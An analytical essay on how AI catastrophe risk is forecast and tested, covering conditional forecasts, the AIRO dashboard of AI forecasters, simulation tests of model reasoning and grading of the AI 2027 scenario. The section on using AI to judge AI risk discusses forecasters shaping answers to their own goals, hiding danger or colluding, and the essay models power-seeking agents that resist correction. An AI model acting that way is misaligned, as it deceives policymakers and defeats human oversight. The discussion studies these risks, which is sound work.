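Experts pointed out to Alexander that a causal forecast of this kind combines conditional forecasts. The forecaster estimates the risk for every combination of the law and the variables that might affect both the law and the risk. Ten yes-or-no variables produce far too many combinations for people to work through, but an AI system could do it easily. At least one company is already trying something like this, although Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

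The method corrects only for common causes that somebody thought to include. It also gives the wrong answer if the modeller holds fixed something that the law itself changes. For example, if the law works by making companies deploy fewer agents, comparing worlds with equal numbers of agents would hide its effect.

The same doubt applies to published forecasts about safeguards. In Williams and colleagues' survey on biological risk, experts thought two sets of safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. This is an estimate of the safeguards' effect only if the experts assumed the world was otherwise the same. Some may have assumed that governments that impose safeguards would also be better at stopping epidemics, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may have assumed that governments would act only after a frightening incident, which would understate it.

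A question-writer can reduce the confusion by specifying why the policy came about. For example, the question could ask forecasters to assume that a court ruling unrelated to AI safety brought the law into force. Such a question will probably never resolve, but forecasters can explain their answers. The difference between this forecast and their ordinary conditional forecast shows how much they infer from the fact that the law passed.

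### Forecasts from AI systems and from experts

AI systems can produce far more conditional forecasts than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard from the previous section, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), depends on this. It launched on 11 September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. These had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index among eligible models, counting only one from each model family. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

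The table compares AIRO's median forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with those of the LEAP experts, who answered a similar question about three months earlier. LEAP also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

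| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI systems' and experts' forecasts are fairly close for 2030, but for 2050 and 2100 AIRO's ordinary forecasts are higher than the experts' forecasts under rapid progress. The experts' written reasons suggest a possible explanation. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

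LEAP's figures are easy to use with Jeffrey's rule. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, with risks of 1% and 5%, the overall 2% for 2050 would correspond to a 25% chance of rapid progress (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%). If later forecasts raised that chance to 50%, the risk would rise to 3%. The figures for 2030 imply almost the same chance of rapid progress, 24%, but those for 2100 imply 38%. The figures don't fit together exactly because each is a median of different people's answers and because progress could fall between the two scenarios. The calculation also assumes that the risk within each scenario stays the same. If AI progressed rapidly because developers had found a way to make it much more reliable, 5% might be too high.

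AIRO's conditional forecasts concern a nearer event, the highest score on the Epoch index on 10 March 2027, for which its models' median forecast was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if the score reaches the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the risk by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's experts gave a much larger ratio for 2030, more than 12 to 1 between rapid and slow progress, but they compared two very different scenarios, while AIRO's ratio is for a moderately high test score six months away.

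Neither ratio measures what would happen if somebody deliberately sped up AI progress. A high score in March 2027 might reflect heavier investment or fiercer competition between companies, either of which could increase the risk by itself. A government that divided by 1.42 to estimate how much a slowdown would help could overestimate or underestimate the benefit.

AIRO's headline figure can also change without any news about AI risk, because new models will replace the current four as they reach the top of the index. If a new model with the same 2050 forecast as GPT-6 Astra (7.5%) replaced Opus 5 (1.5%), the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%. A modeller who follows the dashboard should therefore compare each model's forecast with that model's earlier forecasts.

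### How well AI systems handle conditions

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

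Testing this in the real world is hard because history happens only once. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, play it forward many times, and see how often each event follows. They can also change one thing in the saved game and measure its effect. In a pilot in June 2026, Lee and colleagues switched one civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, though they describe this part of the work as a demonstration.

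In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) reported fuller results in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a longer paper with the same short title. They gave 24 AI models a written report on each of eight Freeciv games, and replayed each game 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. In 400 cases, they had a model forecast an event, gave it a true fact about what happened later in the game, and then had it forecast the event again.

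When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often adjusted by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. The average squared error was 0.119, the same as being wrong by 34 percentage points every time. No model did better than a forecast that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in the other games, which had an error of 0.064.

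Most of the models' error came from misjudging how the game would develop, not from weak conditional reasoning. Someone who knew the event's true probability but ignored the new fact would have had an error of only 0.015. A human beginner might have done no better than the models.

The models did better when they forecast the effect of a vaccine in a simulated epidemic. All 23 that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But vaccines and epidemics follow well-known rules. When the models forecast the same epidemics without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 beat standard equations given the same report. Nobody has such equations for AI takeover, so the Freeciv results may be the better guide to how AI systems would handle the links in a risk model.

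A third simulation, based on the city-building game *SimCity*, tested forecasts of rare events. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. This gap might suggest that AIRO's figures are also too high, but part of it comes from how the researchers chose the events. They picked events that were unlikely given the full state of the game, while the models saw only a summary. Even an ideal forecaster with that summary would overestimate the probability of such events on average, and correspondingly underestimate the probability of others. The researchers also used the lowest available reasoning settings where they could, whereas AIRO's models do their own research.

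Models can also set their forecast ranges too low, which could directly affect AIRO's conditional forecasts. An outcome should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, and in a test on historical American measles cases, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time. If AIRO's models set their range for the Epoch index too low, the "fast" outcome would be the more likely one. This is a real possibility because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

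Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with each other, and those from AI systems often aren't. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that forecasting systems usually handle each question separately, so nothing keeps the answers consistent. In its example, an AI forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The paper argues that the system should go back to the evidence behind both forecasts and reconcile it, because just adjusting the numbers until they are consistent may make the better forecast worse.

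Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how inconsistent a language model's probabilities are by calculating the guaranteed profit from betting against them. For events from stock market data, this profit grew as the logical connections between the events became richer. Irrelevant details in the question could make it about ten times larger. This is a warning for risk modellers, whose variables are closely connected by design. Modellers could apply the method today to forecasts about 2100, because it doesn't require known outcomes.

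### Using AI systems to judge AI risk

Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which they call epistemic circularity: the AI forecasters are the same kind of system as those whose danger they are estimating. Any blind spot that makes AI systems dangerous might also distort their forecasts. As AI forecasters become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, they might shape their answers to suit their own goals. Policymakers may also distrust an AI system's estimate of AI risk, even if it is accurate.

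One reply is that AI systems have earned some trust by forecasting other things well. On the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, several have probably matched superforecasters. This track record addresses the worry about incompetence better than the worry about dishonesty, because an AI system that wanted to hide a danger could forecast elections and share prices accurately and still understate the probability of AI takeover.

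AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the experts', which one would not expect from systems trying to make AI look safe. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because an honest forecast might have been even higher. Researchers could test for bias by checking whether a model assigns lower risks to its own developer's systems than to a competitor's.

Jackson and colleagues don't think the problem is a reason to exclude AI forecasts, partly because there are few human experts. They recommend testing the forecasts rigorously, using several methods and combining AI estimates with human oversight. AIRO's use of four models helps less than it might seem, because only two companies made them, and models that learned from much of the same text may share mistakes.

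In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasts a much larger role. A government or outside agency would build a set of AI forecasters and let them read the code, training records and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would separately estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company deployed its new system. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation before anyone had seen the dangerous ability in a test. To guard against collusion among the forecasters, Abaluck would use models of different origins and check them against human forecasters.

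These forecasts would draw on evidence that outside forecasters don't have, but they would be conditional on deployment, and a company's own safety tests affect whether it deploys a system. The forecast could be low partly because the AI forecasters expect the company to hold back anything that looks dangerous. If the company then did less of its own testing because the forecast was low, the risk would be higher than the forecast.

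## Can resolved questions show which risk model is right?

Models that assign different probabilities to catastrophe often assign different probabilities to nearer events too. Whether or not one of those events happens, the outcome favours the model that gave it the higher probability.

### Comparing two models by likelihood

Suppose models X and Y each gave probabilities to four possible events in AI progress over one year, and the first three happened. The numbers are invented.

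| Event | Model X | Model Y | Outcome | Probability of the outcome, X divided by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.5 | Happened | 1.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.5 | Happened | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.4 | Happened | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.2 | Did not happen | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 |

If the events are independent under each model, the ratios multiply:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 0.875 ≈ 1.84

Someone who thought the models equally credible beforehand should now give X a probability of 1.84 / 2.84, or 65%. The logarithm of 1.84 is the difference between the models' total log scores, so comparing those scores is equivalent.

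Four questions of this kind are weak evidence. Even if X's probabilities were exactly right, the four answers would favour Y 37% of the time, and it would take about 80 independent questions on average to reach 95% confidence in X. Fewer questions are needed when the models disagree more. If X had given an event a 90% chance and Y had given it 10%, the event happening would have raised the probability that X is right from 50% to 90%.

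### What the answers leave untouched

In the three-step model, A is wide deployment of AI agents, M is power-seeking by some of them, and F is the failure of attempts to correct them. Suppose the probability of A is 0.8 and that of M is 0.25 in both X and Y, but the probability of F is 0.10 in X and 0.01 in Y. The chance of catastrophe is then 2% under X and 0.2% under Y. With equal weight on the two models, the average is 1.1%. If the four answers raise the weight on X to 65%, the average rises to 1.4%, even though those answers are not evidence about F.

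That rise comes entirely from treating each model's forecasts of AI progress and its figure for F as a package. A modeller could equally well combine X's forecasts with Y's figure, or the reverse. The table starts all four combinations at 25% and shows how the answers change those probabilities.

| | F = 0.10 | F = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| X's forecasts of AI progress | 25% → 32% | 25% → 32% |
| Y's forecasts of AI progress | 25% → 18% | 25% → 18% |

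The two values of F remain equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 1.1%. Progress and F may well be connected, because faster progress leaves people less time to learn how to correct AI systems. But a modeller who believes this should quantify the connection in the model, so that others can dispute it.

Even a question about the disputed variable may not test it cleanly, because predictions also rest on other assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. One candidate question about M asks whether AI companies will report withdrawing an agent that took control of money or accounts. Suppose a "yes" has a 90% chance if M is true and companies are open about such incidents, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the modeller was 95% sure that companies would be open, a "no" lowers the probability of M from 0.25 to 0.05. If the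 modeller was only 60% sure, it falls to 0.13, because secrecy could also explain the "no".

Both reactions are reasonable, but a modeller who didn't write down beforehand how open they expected companies to be can choose the more comfortable one once the question has resolved.

### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity was held partly to find out whether better forecasters hold different views about long-run risk. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

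Once 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The medians did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy, and the correlations were near zero and not statistically significant.

This is a poor test of the long-run estimates. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and the noise would hide a weak correlation. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions can't show who would recognise a break with the past, and disagreements about AI catastrophe are about such a break.

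The groups' forecasts did differ on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
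| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But language models improved faster than expected, and that one development explains much of all four results, so the true ratio may be closer to that of a single question, which is between 2 and 4. The experts also gave higher estimates of AI extinction risk, but these results don't support those estimates, because the four outcomes concern how fast AI improves and not whether people can control it.

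On the climate questions, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on both climate and AI, but on AI this made them less accurate. Their record seems to reflect a general expectation of slow change more than special knowledge of either field.

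More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the more sceptical superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91).

### The record on AI progress through 2026

The underestimates continued after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

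He includes his own forecasts, some of which he made for the LEAP survey, and they were also too low.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
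| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A day later, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checks such proofs, certified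 it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Todd identifies the assumptions behind his errors, which is more useful to a modeller than knowing only that his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected AI to be much better at hard problems with known answers than at finding new ideas. The results in mathematics are direct evidence against that assumption, at least where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

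He chose which forecasts to include in his comparison, so they are not a random sample. The comparison also includes a success for the slower view, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. A model would have done badly if it assumed that society would change as fast as test scores.

The record is a good reason to expect AI capabilities sooner, but this changes some risk models surprisingly little. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises had already given 80% to the first, that it becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. Their median probabilities for all six multiply to 0.21%, and raising the first to 100% would increase that only to 0.26%. The result is low mainly because of the later premises, which Todd's comparison doesn't test.

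### AI 2027 and its grades

Few groups have exposed a model to public checking as thoroughly as the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario included figures that anyone could check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had earlier written a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In an informal assessment, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the earlier scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it covered.

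Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely (their modal forecast), not their median forecast. The possibility of very late outcomes can put the median years after the mode. Events that run somewhat behind the scenario may therefore still match what its authors expected overall.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year with events. These are some of the results.

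| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June | Reached by October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI personal assistants struggle to gain wide use | Yes | Yes |

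Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to the grading post, they predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%. The post also says they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue.

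To combine the quantitative results, the project estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The scenario has AI taking over research during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become 32, which puts the start in December 2027.

The figure depends heavily on what goes into the average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 0.75. It was also unclear which prediction to use for coding time horizons. These had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published. The two ratios differ because the published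 curve contained an error.

Measuring the scenario by a single pace also makes it hard to refute, because if everything happens late, the authors can keep the story and move the dates back. They also ask whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", and by August 2026 they had found some that were. In the scenario, China brings its AI projects together under state control by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports no sign of this. It calls public awareness of AI the group's biggest predictive error, but suggests that the measure may have been at fault, because the chosen survey showed no change although AI seemed much more prominent. That explanation may be right, but it also blames a side assumption for a failed prediction.

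The August regrading put the overall pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Part of the change since February may have occurred because the authors dropped some of the older predictions.

### What changed the forecast in November 2026

The group's forecasts became later during 2025, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, his median was November 2027, while his co-authors Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland gave January 2029 and January 2030.

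The largest revision followed an investigation by METR. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) explains that a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

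Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same answer (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a factor of at least 1.7 in November below 4%. The new figure was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although AI's contribution to research had been behind schedule in the February grading.

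They updated the model by filtering its simulated futures, each of which has different parameter values. They kept only the futures in which AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, then looked at what happened next. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

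Filtering applies Bayes' rule by simulation, but it treats METR's estimate as exact. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Suppose METR's method would give a result this high 80% of the time if the true factor were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. A forecaster who started from the model's 4% should raise the probability to only 18%, and suspect that the estimate was too high.

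Lifland and colleagues had reason to trust the estimate more than this suggests, because several simpler methods also pointed to 2027 or 2028. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. However, these methods are not independent. Several rely on information from Anthropic, so an error in the company's measurements could affect more than one.

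METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the result should have surprised fewer people, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He also notes that the unreleased models point to a continuing acceleration, though the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability.

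The paper does not settle which part of its model was wrong. It considers both different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, and calls the analysis highly preliminary. If the structure is wrong, the futures that passed the filter may match November's figure for the wrong reasons, and their later dates would not be reliable.

The new forecast will also need careful scoring because, like all the group's forecasts since August, it assumes that companies advance as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027 and the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't appear, the forecast will not have failed. Someone would need to define in advance how much of a slowdown counts.

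### Testing a model of something that has never happened

A catastrophe model's main output is even harder to test than a timelines forecast. Suppose X gives a 2% chance of catastrophe in a period and Y gives 0.2%. A period without a catastrophe favours Y by a ratio of only 0.998 to 0.98, so reaching 95% confidence in Y would take about 160 such periods in a row. Jackson and colleagues note that experts also dispute the structure of the scenarios, so agreement about every probability in one model would not show that it was the right model.

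Modellers can still use sensitivity analysis to find out where an error would matter most. They change one input at a time and record the effect on the result. The ranges below are invented, but they reflect how much less people know about the later steps of the three-step model.

| Variable | Original value | Plausible range | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide deployment | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.5% to 2.4% |
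| M: power-seeking | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.4% to 4.8% |
| F: correction fails | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.4 | 0.2% to 8% |

Uncertainty about F matters most here, and F also has the fewest forecasting questions. The analysis shows where to look for evidence, but a model can pass it and still be wrong. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project based its forecast on coding time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift. All three measures gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. Yet within three months, METR had a result that was unexpected under the model. The three methods otherwise used the same model and the same person's guesses about the inputs, so their agreement was weaker support than it seemed.

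Researchers can also test a model's components. Engineers who have never seen a reactor melt down can still count how often its pumps fail. In the typical simulation that survives the November filter, AI matched a median human researcher's judgement by September 2026, a result researchers can test directly. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that one of Anthropic's models was level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

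F could be tested in a similar way. Suppose companies recorded 20 small incidents in which an agent exceeded its authority, and corrected the agent each time. If small failures are as hard to correct as large ones, this record would be 6.7 times more likely with F at 0.01 than with F at 0.10, so even odds between the two values would shift to 87% for the lower one. But a more capable agent with more to gain might resist in ways that the agents in the small incidents never tried. The record would then be evidence about a different variable, and someone would have to estimate how well it applies to F.

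A model can also combine its components wrongly even when each one is accurate. A modeller might estimate A, M and F accurately but miss that the same careless companies are responsible for all three. Checking for this requires questions about joint outcomes, such as whether the companies with the most incidents are also the slowest to correct them.

Forecasters' revisions provide one more kind of evidence, and it doesn't require the ultimate question to resolve. Someone whose beliefs are consistent can't expect to keep changing their mind by large amounts. If p is their current probability, then on average:

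total of squared future changes ≤ p × (1 − p)

For a forecaster who starts at 10%, the limit is 0.09. If the forecaster then switches between 10% and 30% every month for a year, the squared changes add up to 12 × 0.2², or 0.48. One person might exceed the limit by chance, but a group that exceeds it on average is reacting too strongly to news.

A stricter check is to compare forecasters' updates with the updates they said in advance they would make, as McCaslin and colleagues propose to do in 2030. A published model already allows a version of this check. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the indicators it would watch, including AI's effect on research, but did not say how far each possible result would move its forecasts. Readers could work this out from the model it released in August, by filtering the simulations for a factor of 1.7 before METR published its result.
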